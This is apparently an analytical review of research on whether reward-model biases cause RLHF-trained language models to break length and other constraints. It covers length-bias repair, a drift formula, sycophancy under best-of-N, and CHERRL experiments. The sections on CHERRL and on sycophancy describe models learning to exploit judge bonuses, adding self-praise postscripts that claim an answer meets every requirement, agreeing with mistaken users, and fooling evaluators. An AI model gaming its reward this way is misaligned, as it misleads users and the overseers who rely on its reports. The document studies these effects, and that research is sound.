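Even if repairing the judge reduces violations, the old judge may not have caused them. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) show why in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, although they measured average length and did not test any stated length limits.

The researchers used a language model to rewrite answers in two ways, changing either the length or the content while keeping the other the same. Suppose a judge prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. If the preference reverses when the researchers cut A to B's length without changing its meaning, the original preference depended on length. By this test, 47% of about 50,000 pairs showed length bias, though the researchers had sampled only pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. They then retrained judges on the pairs in which the preference reversed, together with pairs whose answers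 had the same length but different content.

Next they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SFT, followed by PPO against either the original judge or one of two repaired judges. In the benchmark's units, average length was:

- 1,385 for the base model
- 2,061 after SFT
- 2,048 after PPO with the original judge
- 1,072 and 1,118 after PPO with the repaired judges

The original judge favored longer answers. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, it agreed with them only 25% of the time. But training with this judge did not lengthen the model's answers, because they had already grown longer during SFT. Noise is unlikely to explain this result, since the extended version of the paper by Kim and colleagues gives three runs for each model, and the average lengths for the SFT runs and the runs with the original judge all lie between 2,043 and 2,071. Repairing the judge nearly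 halved the length, so someone who saw only the PPO results might wrongly conclude that the biased judge had doubled it.

A little algebra shows what the comparison can establish. As a simplification, treat the change in length during training as a sum. Let *b* be the push from the old judge's bias, *r* the push from the repaired judge's treatment of length, and *e* the effect of everything else in the training:

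$$\Delta_{\text{old}} = b + e, \qquad \Delta_{\text{repaired}} = r + e$$

$$\Delta_{\text{old}} - \Delta_{\text{repaired}} = b - r$$

The causal claim is that *b* is greater than zero, but the experiment measures *b* − *r*, which equals *b* only if the repair removed the bias without introducing another.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, *b* − *r* is between 930 and 976. If the repaired judges were neutral about length, the old judge's bias increased length by that much, and something else in the training reduced it by about the same amount. If nothing else in the training reduced length, the bias had almost no effect and the repaired judges rewarded short answers.

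The paper's measurements don't show whether the repaired judges became neutral about length or were scoring at random. The judges agreed with people about half the time on pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, which fits either explanation. They also scored about 50% on a general benchmark of two-way choices, the score expected from guessing.

Singhal and colleagues' result on Stack has a milder form of the same problem. Their balanced judge's scores had almost no correlation with length, yet training with it produced answers that were on average 55 tokens shorter than the SFT model's. Either the new judge or something else in the training favored shorter answers.

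In the DPO experiments by Cai and colleagues, *r* is clearly below zero for violations of "or less" limits, because the additional pairs penalize them. Qwen Base's violation rate was 76 points lower with response-conditioned DPO than with ordinary DPO, but that could have happened even if the original bias had no effect. If the SFT model already broke 94% of the limits and ordinary DPO left that rate unchanged, the new pairs would have overridden a habit that the bias didn't cause.

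Compliance with "or more" limits also rose, from 89.0% to 97.5% in Llama Base and from 84.3% to 100% in Qwen Instruct. If the new training had only removed a preference for length, compliance with these minimums should have fallen or stayed the same. A signal that rewards obeying the limit should improve compliance with both minimums and maximums, as happened here.

The repair weakens one rival explanation, that the models were unable to comply. After response-conditioned DPO, Llama Base met 94.5% of "or less" limits. Its answers averaged 119 words and beat the SFT model's on quality 65% of the time. A model of that size can evidently learn to stay under a maximum without giving empty answers. Matching an exact length may be harder, and researchers still develop dedicated training for length instructions, such as *LARFT* (2026), which uses targets from 10 to 4,000 words.

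Removing a judge's length bias may also not make it better at checking other constraints. On a test of precise instruction following with four answer choices, Kim and colleagues' repaired judges picked the right answer between 20% and 26% of the time, compared with 28% for the original judge and 25% for guessing.

To test whether the judge's bias causes models to break length limits, researchers need a correction that removes the judge's preference for length without rewarding compliance. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) describes roughly this kind of method. It fits a curve to the relation between length and the judge's score, then uses the curve to separate the two. Using the corrected judge with DPO reduced verbosity. Researchers could try the same kind of correction on prompts with stated limits, measuring violation rates both before and after training.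 If the judge's bias had been causing models to write too much, removing it should reduce violations of "or less" limits. It should also increase violations of "or more" limits where models had been meeting the minimum only because they wrote too much.

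## Does the judge's measured preference predict how the model changes?

Scoring a few thousand answers with a finished judge takes far less compute than training a model against it. If those scores predicted which habits would grow, researchers could catch a harmful bias before training a model. A close match between what a judge favors and how a model later changes would also lend some support to the claim that the judge's bias causes the change. The scores do predict a good deal, but the measurement that predicts best doesn't isolate a preference for answers that break instructions, and the one that comes closest to isolating it can miss most of the change.

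### Pairs that differ in one trait

Researchers measure a judge's preference for a trait using matched pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, only in that trait. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

The researchers used a language model to rewrite an ordinary answer with more of the trait, then to rewrite that version with the trait removed. In the paper's example of jargon, a plain remark about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The judge saw only the two rewrites, because it might have reacted to the rewriter's style if it had compared one of them with the original.

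The researchers tested four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). For each trait, three people voted on each of 100 pairs of answers. The researchers report skew, the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with more of the trait, and miscalibration, the share in which the judge's choice differed from the majority vote.

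Judges chose the list-formatted answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier answer 60.1%. Averaged over the five traits, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

People may share a judge's preference, so a high skew isn't necessarily a fault. People mostly shared the preference for lists, where the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. A judge with a normal-looking skew can also be faulty. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did but disagreed with people on roughly 40% of those pairs, so they evidently preferred flattery in different pairs. The commercial judges chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

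All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked there for the source of the biases. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was only 54.4%, yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Across the five traits, the amount of a trait correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the matched pairs and at −0.12 with people's choices. The reward models seem to have turned weak patterns in the data into strong preferences, much as Singhal and colleagues' reward models did with length.

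When the researchers fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted trait lost, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement rose by about four or five points on lists and flattery, because the reward models had not previously favored those traits more than people did. These results concern how preference data affects reward models, and none of them involve training a policy.

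### Newer judges and their biases

Researchers can no longer assume that a judge favors long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and strong, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, a padded correct answer of about 477, and an incorrect answer of about 184. A judge that ignored padding would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

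The one older judge did better when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer ones did worse, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity and seem to have overcorrected. Training against such a judge might even make a model less likely to overshoot a length limit, but more likely to miss a minimum length.

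The preference for length is also much weaker than in the judges Singhal and colleagues studied in 2023. When the five judges scored many answers to the same prompt, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged about 0.10. The equivalent figures for the 2023 judges were between 0.55 and 0.72. This comparison is rough because the prompts and models differ.

Agreement with mistaken users has been harder to remove. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a judge scored the right answer highest when the user offered no opinion. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the judges favored agreement with the user on 24% to 63% of these questions, depending on the judge. Judges also gave lower scores to correct answers that expressed uncertainty. The researchers did not examine how much models pick up these biases in training, and they expect the starting policy and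 the algorithm to affect this too.

### A formula for drift

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia supply the missing step from scores to behavior, at least for an idealized kind of training. They suppose that training maximizes the judge's average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and that it does so perfectly. The trained policy then has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

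Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the judge's score for that answer. π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the reference policy writes the answer, and π\*(*y* | *x*) is the probability after training. A larger β means a stronger push towards high scores and a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Z*(*x*) is the average of *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> over the reference policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

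Now let *g* equal 1 if an answer has some trait, such as breaking a word limit, and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *g* is the violation rate. Shapira and colleagues prove that the drift on a given prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

𝔼 is an average over a policy's answers, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when violating answers tend to have larger factors than compliant ones. The right-hand side depends only on the reference policy's answers and the judge's scores for them, so a researcher can in principle calculate the drift before training.

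For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance splits into parts that are easier to interpret:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{p_1\, p_0\, (m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

The reference policy breaks the limit in a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of its answers and keeps it in a share *p*<sub>0</sub>. The average of *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> is *m*<sub>1</sub> over the violating answers and *m*<sub>0</sub> over the compliant ones. The sign of *m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub> sets the direction of the drift. The product *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>0</sub> measures how much the reference policy varies between breaking and keeping the limit. It is largest when half of the answers break the limit and zero when all or none do.

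When the push is weak (β is small), the drift is approximately β*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>0</sub> times the reward gap, so measuring the reward gap is a sensible place to start.

### The formula applied to a word limit

Suppose a prompt sets a limit of 50 words and the reference policy breaks it 20% of the time. The judge scores violating answers 0.5 points higher than compliant ones, with the scores otherwise spread out in the same way, and β is 2. Then *m*<sub>1</sub> is *e*<sup>2 × 0.5</sup> = *e*, or about 2.72, times as large as *m*<sub>0</sub>. Training multiplies the odds of a violation by that ratio:

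$$\frac{p_1'}{p_0'} = \frac{p_1}{p_0} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

The primes mark the shares after training. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and rise to 0.68, a violation rate of about 40%. The same calculation gives very different results for other starting rates.

| Violation rate before training | Reward gap | Violation rate after training | Drift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2.7% | 1.7 |
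| 20% | 0.5 | 40.5% | 20.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 96.1% | 6.1 |
| 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 |

Two of these models end up breaking the limit about 40% of the time. In one, training with the judge doubled the violation rate. The other already broke the limit that often after training on supervised data, and training with a judge that had no preference didn't change the rate. The final violation rate alone therefore can't identify the cause.

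The table also shows that equal biases can produce very different amounts of drift. The reward gap is 0.5 in four of the rows, but the drift ranges from 1.7 to 23.1 points. A smaller bias can even produce more drift, as a gap of 0.25 raises a starting rate of 40% by about 12 points, seven times the rise that a gap of 0.5 produces from a starting rate of 1%. A researcher who plotted reward gap against drift for a dozen models could therefore find a weak correlation even if the judges had caused all of the drift. Comparing changes in the logarithm of the odds would help, because the logarithm rises by exactly 1 in every row with a gap of 0.5.

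Averaging over prompts causes a similar problem. A 20% violation rate might mean that the model breaks the limit one time in five on every prompt, or that it always breaks the limit on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest. In the second case, *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>0</sub> is zero for every prompt, so the formula gives no drift whatever the judge prefers. Researchers need to sample several answers to each prompt to tell these cases apart.

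The size of a reward gap can't be interpreted without knowing β, which sets the strength of the penalty, and the judge's scale. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as weakening the penalty by that factor. Two judges can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. The skew in a matched-pair audit reflects only which answer wins, not by how much, so it can't be put into the formula.

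The reward gap can even point in the opposite direction from annotators' overall preference. Shapira and colleagues show that, if a reward model fits its data perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds with which annotators choose a violating answer over a compliant one. If annotators chose the violating answer with a probability of 62% in every comparison, the gap would be about 0.5. But if nine in ten violating answers each had a 60% chance of winning, and the rest were so bad that they had only a 1% chance, violating answers would win 54% of comparisons overall and the gap would still be slightly negative. This is because the log-odds for the very bad answers are negative enough to outweigh the small positive log-odds for the others.

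The average reward gap can also predict the wrong direction of change when optimization is strong. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which a few high-scoring answers cause this. Suppose every violating answer scores 1, while 90% of compliant answers score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Violating answers then score 0.5 more on average. If 20% of the model's answers are violations at the start, weak optimization (β = 0.2) raises the rate to 20.7%. Stronger optimization (β = 1) lowers it to about 4%, because the model concentrates on the compliant answers that score 5. If the gap had been a constant 0.5, the stronger optimization would have raised the rate to 29%.

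### Sycophancy under best-of-N selection

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on factual questions in which the user states a mistaken belief or doubts a correct answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. The researchers generated 128 answers per prompt, using the system prompt to instruct the model to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They then scored the answers with three small public reward models, which had between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

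The judges gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts and favored correction on most of the others. According to the formula, training against these judges should make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less on others. The overall effect would depend on the size of the score gaps and the reference policy's initial behavior.

The researchers applied pressure without training by using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes *N* answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and only the highest-scoring answer is kept. As *N* grew, sycophancy increased on prompts with a positive gap and decreased on prompts with a negative one, as predicted.

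This result was partly guaranteed, because the same judge measured the gap and picked the winners, and a judge that scores agreeing answers higher will tend to pick them. The gap also carried over from one set of answers to another, which is more informative. The researchers measured it on answers that one model had been told how to write, and it predicted the direction of change for answers that a different model wrote without such instructions.

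Another difference is that best-of-N depends only on how the judge ranks the answers, while the training formula depends on how far apart their scores are. If a model starts with a 20% violation rate and the judge scores every violating answer just 0.01 points above every compliant one, picking the best of four answers raises the violation rate to 59%, because a violating answer wins whenever the four include one. Training with β = 2 would raise it only to about 20.3%.

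In their one comparison involving training itself, Shapira and colleagues found that a public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from. They report this result for the full set of prompts, but the theory's distinctive prediction is that sycophancy should rise on positive-gap prompts and fall on the rest. An overall increase in a single trained model is consistent with the theory, but also with almost any other explanation of why post-training makes models agreeable.

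The measured gaps may also reflect something other than agreement. Shapira and colleagues note that the two system prompts could have produced different styles, perhaps warmer in one case and drier in the other, and they did not control for length or sentiment. The formula covers any yes-or-no trait, but agreeing with a user isn't the same as breaking an instruction, so gaps measured for sycophancy don't show how these judges would score a 140-word answer to a request for 50 words.

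### Forecasts made before training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence have since tested the covariance approach on real training runs. Their paper, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, examines what happens when developers change the judge partway through training. They started from six partly trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. For each version, they sampled answers, scored them with the old and edited judges, and calculated how strongly each trait varied with the difference between the two scores. They fixed these values as their forecasts, then trained for 200 more steps with each judge.

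Most of the edited judges had a planted bias for or against headers, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources. The comparison judge went through the same retraining without a planted bias, so the difference between the runs came from the bias.

The researchers compared two ways of predicting how the model would change. One used the covariance between a trait and the change in score across the model's own answers, calculated separately for each prompt. The other used matched pairs. For example, they deleted the headers from an answer, left every other character in place, and measured how much the score fell. They did this with both judges to find the change in how much each header added to the score.

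| | Covariance in the model's own answers | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct directions, out of 20 clear forecasts | 20 | 20 |
| Share of the total change explained | 82% | 50% |
| Headers | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |

Both methods correctly predicted the direction of every change, which is good evidence that training passes a judge's preferences on to the model. They differed mainly on length. Matched pairs can measure a judge's preference only for traits that the researchers delete, and no deletion isolated length. When a judge rewarded headers more, longer answers also scored higher because they tended to contain headers, and the model's answers got longer. Only the covariance captured this effect.

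The covariance predicts change well because it includes everything that accompanies a trait in the model's own writing, but this also makes it weaker evidence for the causal claim. Because it includes the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe, violations could have a positive covariance with the score even if the judge had no preference for them. A successful forecast would establish that the judge's scores drive violations up, but researchers would need matched pairs to find out whether the judge prefers the violations themselves.

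The 82% figure also somewhat overstates the forecasts' accuracy. The researchers fitted one scaling factor per trait to the results, so the forecasts supplied the directions and relative sizes of the changes but not their absolute sizes. They also excluded two of the eight planted edits, under a rule they had set beforehand, because many answers in those runs grew until they hit the length cap. In a stricter test, they used replacement reward models without planted preferences and kept the scaling factors from the earlier runs. The forecasts got all seven clear directions right and explained 66% of the change.

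Training did not reach the endpoint the idealized formula predicts. After 200 steps, the fitted scaling factors were between 41 and 49, while perfect optimization would imply a factor of 200. Longer runs leveled off, but still short of the predicted level. Cutting the penalty to a quarter should have quadrupled the eventual change in formatting, but the change less than doubled. The example with the 50-word limit is therefore a better guide to how drift depends on the starting rate than to what a particular training run would do.

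Wang and colleagues counted headers, list markers and tokens, and did not study whether answers broke constraints in the prompt. The same procedure could work for constraint violations. A researcher could sample 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts with word limits, have a program flag the violations, and calculate their covariance with the judge's scores. The researcher would then need a training run to confirm the forecast.

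### Preferences that shift during training

A reward gap measured at the start of training describes the answers the model writes then. Training changes those answers, and the gap can change with them. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained small models against two reward models and then probed them for sycophancy and fabrication.

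The formula suggests that sycophancy should stay at about the same rate when judges neither reward nor penalize it, and it did. The judges gave answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion about the same score as answers that didn't, with differences between −0.21 and +0.18 standard deviations. Training changed the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions by at most 9 percentage points. However, the training prompts rarely contained a mistaken belief for the model to agree with, which weakens the test.

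The fabrication results show that the initial gap can fail to predict how a model changes. The researchers asked about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, and one SFT model invented details in 83% of cases. The Llama-based judge scored that model's inventions the same as its honest expressions of uncertainty, so the initial gap was zero. After training against this judge, the model fabricated only 17% of the time because it had learned to deflect factual questions, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. By then the judge scored fabrication about half a standard deviation lower than responses without fabrication.

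Perhaps a few deflecting answers scored very well from the beginning but barely affected the average, like the rare compliant answers that score 5 in the example. The model might also have learned to deflect on ordinary prompts, where deflecting earned higher scores, and then done the same on questions about things that don't exist. In either case, someone who saw a gap of zero and predicted no change would have been wrong by 66 points.

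The forecasting experiments showed a similar shift. After edits that made the judge value headers less, the models at first changed about as much as forecast, but by step 200 they had changed two to three times that much. In later runs, Wang and colleagues recalculated the covariance at step 400 and found that the incentive created by such an edit had either doubled or changed sign, depending on the penalty. They recommend repeating the measurement at checkpoints during training.

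This also limits what an audit can show about a repaired judge. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted points for length. The model's answers got shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither changed when they trained it without the length penalty. They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a repair that removes a bias from one that redirects the pressure onto another trait. To tell the two apart, researchers have to optimize a model against the repaired judge and measure several traits in its answers. A judge could therefore pass a matched-pair audit for overshoot and still push a model towards breaking some other constraint.

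## Planting a known bias in the judge

Researchers can isolate what one bias does to a model in training by planting that bias in the judge, which they can't do by auditing a finished judge. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) for such experiments. They are the team that writes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, not the team that forecast drift.

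After training on instruction-following prompts, the models trained with biased judges met fewer constraints than the model trained without a planted bias, even though none of the planted biases was a preference for responses that broke constraints.

### Two judges and a bonus

Two judges read every answer in CHERRL. One grades it against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer to that prompt should contain. The other looks only for one planted feature and returns 1 if the feature is there and 0 if it isn't. The policy trains on the combined score:

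$$\text{training score} = \text{rubric score} + \alpha \times \text{bonus}$$

The number α sets the size of the bias, and the main experiments use α = 0.5. Rubric scores run from 0 to 1, so the feature adds half the full range to an answer's score. An answer that scores 0.5 on the rubric and has the feature ties with a perfect answer that lacks it.

Wang and colleagues planted four features, one at a time:

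- particular words, such as "empower" in one dataset and a "feel free" closing in the other
- a warm tone, in the form of blessing phrases and friendly closings
- self-praise, such as a postscript declaring that the answer meets every requirement
- a rigid three-part format

The researchers used GRPO to train the policy, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. Both judges ran on the same larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. The training datasets were VerInstruct, which contains instructions with checkable constraints, and HealthBench, which contains medical conversations with grading rubrics. Pairing each of the four features with each dataset gave eight biased settings, and each dataset also had a clean run with no bonus.

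The judge in the clean run was an ordinary language model, so it presumably had biases too. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the rubric judge's by 0.095 on average. That is fairly close, but the judge could still consistently favour longer answers, for instance. Any such bias was present in both the clean and biased runs, so the difference between them mainly reflects the bonus. CHERRL therefore measures the effect of adding one bias, not what an unbiased judge would do.

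### Instruction following after clean and biased training

The researchers used IFBench to test the models trained on VerInstruct. IFBench comes from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* and uses programs to check whether answers meet their constraints. The strict score is the percentage of answers that pass exactly as written.

| Judge during training | IFBench strict score | Change from the start | Difference from the clean run |
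|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | | |
| Clean | 33.3 | +1.6 | |
| Bonus for words | 27.3 | −4.4 | −6.0 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | −4.4 | −6.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | −8.0 | −9.6 |

Only the last column bears on the causal claim, because it compares against the clean run, which had the same prompts, algorithm and rubric judge. The change from the start measures only drift.

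Here the two comparisons give similar results, because the clean run's score barely changed. They differ much more on HealthBench, where clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, a gain of 4.6 points. The model trained with a bonus for warm closings scored 43.2, which is 4.2 points below the clean run. That is still slightly above the starting score, so someone who compared it only with the starting model would conclude that the bonus did no harm. The bonus for words also left the model above its starting score, though 3.0 points below the clean run. Only the bonus for self-praise pushed the score below the start, to 36.1.

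The four distinct IFBench scores are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, on which the models passed 95, 100, 82 and 71. If the runs were independent samples, the standard error of a difference between two such scores would be about 3.7 percentage points. The self-praise model's deficit is 2.6 times that, which is hard to attribute to chance in the selection of prompts. The other two deficits are each 1.6 times the standard error, so neither would be convincing alone. All the models answered the same prompts, so the comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this estimate.

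The same training set-up can produce different models from different random seeds, and a larger test can't remove that randomness. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, but their three biased runs are a rough substitute, since three different bonuses all lowered the score. For this model, a biased judge probably did cause more violations, although the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

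### Did the features themselves break the constraints?

The bonuses rewarded words, a format and self-praise, so it isn't obvious why they should have raised violations.

The features may have broken the constraints directly. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of inflation that has at most 50 words and ends with a question. The model writes a compliant 48-word answer, then adds "This answer fully meets every requirement you set." With that sentence, the answer is 56 words long and no longer ends with a question. Similarly, a three-part format would break a request for two paragraphs.

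On prompts like these, the judge has an adverse preference whenever the bonus for self-praise is larger than the rubric's penalty for breaking the constraint. For example, if the word limit were one of four equally weighted rubric items, breaking it would lower the score by 0.25, while self-praise would raise it by 0.5. The judge would then prefer the answer that breaks the limit, even though nobody designed it to.

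Alternatively, the bonus for self-praise may have interfered with learning to follow constraints. Suppose that, in a group of answers to the same prompt, one meets every constraint and scores 0.9, while another breaks a constraint but scores 1.1, with 0.6 from the rubric and 0.5 for praising itself. The algorithm reinforces the second answer, so the model doesn't learn from that group to follow the constraint.

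Crowding out of this kind can't explain most of the result. If self-praise appeared equally often in compliant and violating answers, the groups in which it helped a violating answer would balance those in which it helped a compliant one. The model would learn about constraints more slowly, but it should not get worse at following them. Its score should be between the starting model's 31.7 and the clean run's 33.3. Slower learning can therefore account for at most 1.6 points of each deficit on IFBench. The other 4.4 points of the deficit for words and format, and the other 8.0 points of the deficit for self-praise, are a decline from the starting level. Crowding out may have mattered more for VerInstruct's own constraints, which the clean run may have learned better than those in IFBench.

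The biased runs may also have deteriorated more broadly. On WritingBench, a test of writing quality, the starting model scored 4.5 and the clean run 4.4, but the three biased runs scored 3.9 or 4.0. The answers may also have grown longer, which would break word limits whether or not they contained the planted word. When Wang and colleagues had language-model agents search the training records for signs of trouble, some agents described the "empower" run as length inflation, though these descriptions are the agents' diagnoses and not measurements of length.

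To help separate these explanations, researchers could delete the planted postscript from each answer and run the IFBench programs again, which would take little compute. If the self-praise model's score then rose from 23.7 to about 33, the postscripts themselves had been breaking the constraints. IFBench's loose scoring is similar, because it also accepts an answer that passes once its first or last line is removed. Wang and colleagues report only the strict scores, and they don't break the failures down by type of constraint.

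What CHERRL implies about ordinary judges depends on whether the favored features or a general deterioration caused the violations. If the features caused them, a bias should mainly increase violations of constraints that conflict with its favored feature. For example, a preference for length would make models exceed maximum word counts but would have little effect on whether they use a banned word. General deterioration would be more worrying, because a bias towards almost anything could then weaken instruction following.

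### When the model finds the bonus

The judges gave the bonus from the first training step, but the models took dozens to hundreds of steps to exploit it. Wang and colleagues define the onset of exploitation as the first step at which the average training score exceeds the average rubric score by a set margin and the feature appears in a set share of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

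| Training data | Planted feature | Onset step | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
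| VerInstruct | Warm tone | Not exploited | | |
| HealthBench | Format | Not exploited | | |

Self-praise did the most damage on both datasets and took the longest to appear. A researcher who stopped training at step 400 might have concluded that the judge was harmless. A short training run that shows no effect is therefore weak evidence that a bias is safe.

In two of the eight settings, the models never exploited the bonus, although it was as large as in the other six. A preference in the judge is evidently not enough by itself to change the policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those settings, since few people end a formatting exercise with a blessing or give medical advice in a rigid three-part structure. This fits the drift formula, in which a trait that the reference policy almost never shows can increase only a little. They think much longer training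 might have made both features appear, but did not test this.

For the other six settings, they propose that a model finds a bonus sooner when the feature tends to accompany good answers. They measured this over the first 60 steps, before any onset, with an odds ratio:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds of the feature among good answers}}{\text{odds of the feature among poor answers}}$$

Here, a good answer scores above 0.5 on the rubric. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and poor answers, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in poor ones. For example, if 10% of good answers contained self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 17% of poor answers did.

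Within each dataset, features with higher ratios have earlier onsets, exactly as the researchers predict. The pattern is less consistent between datasets. The "empower" words had the highest ratio, but their onset came later than that of two HealthBench features with lower ratios.

The ratios also depend on the measurement period. Over the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, the ratio was 1.01 for the format on VerInstruct and 0.78 for the words on HealthBench. By that measure, the format was more closely associated with good answers, yet its onset came 210 steps later than that of the words. With only six settings, the evidence for the relationship is suggestive at best.

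The odds ratio also seems too weak to explain the long delay for self-praise. If half of the answers without self-praise were good, a ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 35% of the answers with it were good. That drop is modest compared with a bonus worth half the scale, so the judge probably favored self-praise on balance from the beginning. The delay may instead have occurred because self-praise was rare at first. The odds ratio can't show this, because it can be the same whether a feature appears in 1% of answers or 40%.

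### Changing the dose

Wang and colleagues also varied α, which helps test whether the bonus causes a feature to spread. If it does, a larger bonus should usually make the feature spread sooner.

On HealthBench, the planted words appeared in 20% of answers by step 139 when α was 0.3, by step 93 when it was 0.5 and by step 80 when it was 1.0. α had less effect on the growth from 20% to 60% of answers, which took another 29, 18 and 20 steps respectively.

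On VerInstruct, the size of the bonus made little difference to how quickly the format spread. Its smoothed frequency reached 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312, although the largest bonus was more than three times the smallest. Wang and colleagues attribute the format's slow spread to the model's difficulty producing it. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time with the format and at least 95% of the time with the others. The algorithm may also have weakened the effect of larger bonuses, because standard GRPO rescales the scores within each group of answers, so doubling a bonus doesn't double its influence.

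But three-part answers might have become more common on VerInstruct even without the bonus, as the model learned to satisfy the rubrics. Counting them in the clean run would show how much the bonus contributed.

The official onset for the format moved earlier as the dose, α, rose, from step 316 to 301 to 262, but this may be partly an artifact of the definition. The gap between the training score and the rubric score equals α times the share of answers that earn the bonus. A gap of 0.10 therefore requires the feature in 33% of answers when α is 0.3 but only 10% when α is 1.0. If the thresholds stayed the same for every dose, a larger bonus would make the onset earlier even if the model behaved identically.

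The dose experiments would test the causal claim better if they included instruction-following scores. Wang and colleagues report the onset and spread of the features at different doses, but they report IFBench scores only for α = 0.5. If violations also increased with the dose, chance differences between single training runs would be a much less likely explanation.

### Damage that an evaluator can miss

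Some of the damage on IFBench did not register on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat ability in which a language model compares answers.

| Model trained on VerInstruct | IFBench strict score | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Clean run | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The model that followed instructions worst had the highest Arena-Hard score. On Arena-Hard alone, the clean run would seem to be the harmful one, and the self-praise bonus would seem to help slightly.

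Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' new habits misled the evaluator, which may have biases of its own. Suppose training lowers an answer's quality by 2 points but adds a confident claim that the answer is complete, and the evaluator gives 2 points for such confidence. The score doesn't change, so it hides the damage. The risk is greatest when the evaluator shares the training judge's biases, because training has pushed the model towards the features that judge overrates. Using the same judge for training and the final test is the extreme case. In IFBench, a program checks each answer, so a model can't raise its word-count score by claiming its answer is complete.

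The Arena-Hard results are only weak evidence that this happened. Compared with the clean run, self-praise raised the Arena-Hard score by 2.0 points after training on VerInstruct but lowered it by 2.1 points after training on HealthBench. An evaluator biased toward self-praise should have rewarded it both times, unless the HealthBench model's answers had become so much worse that the bias couldn't make up for it. The differences are small, and some may be noise. Arena-Hard may also contain few requests with strict limits, in which case a model could get worse at obeying limits without losing many comparisons.

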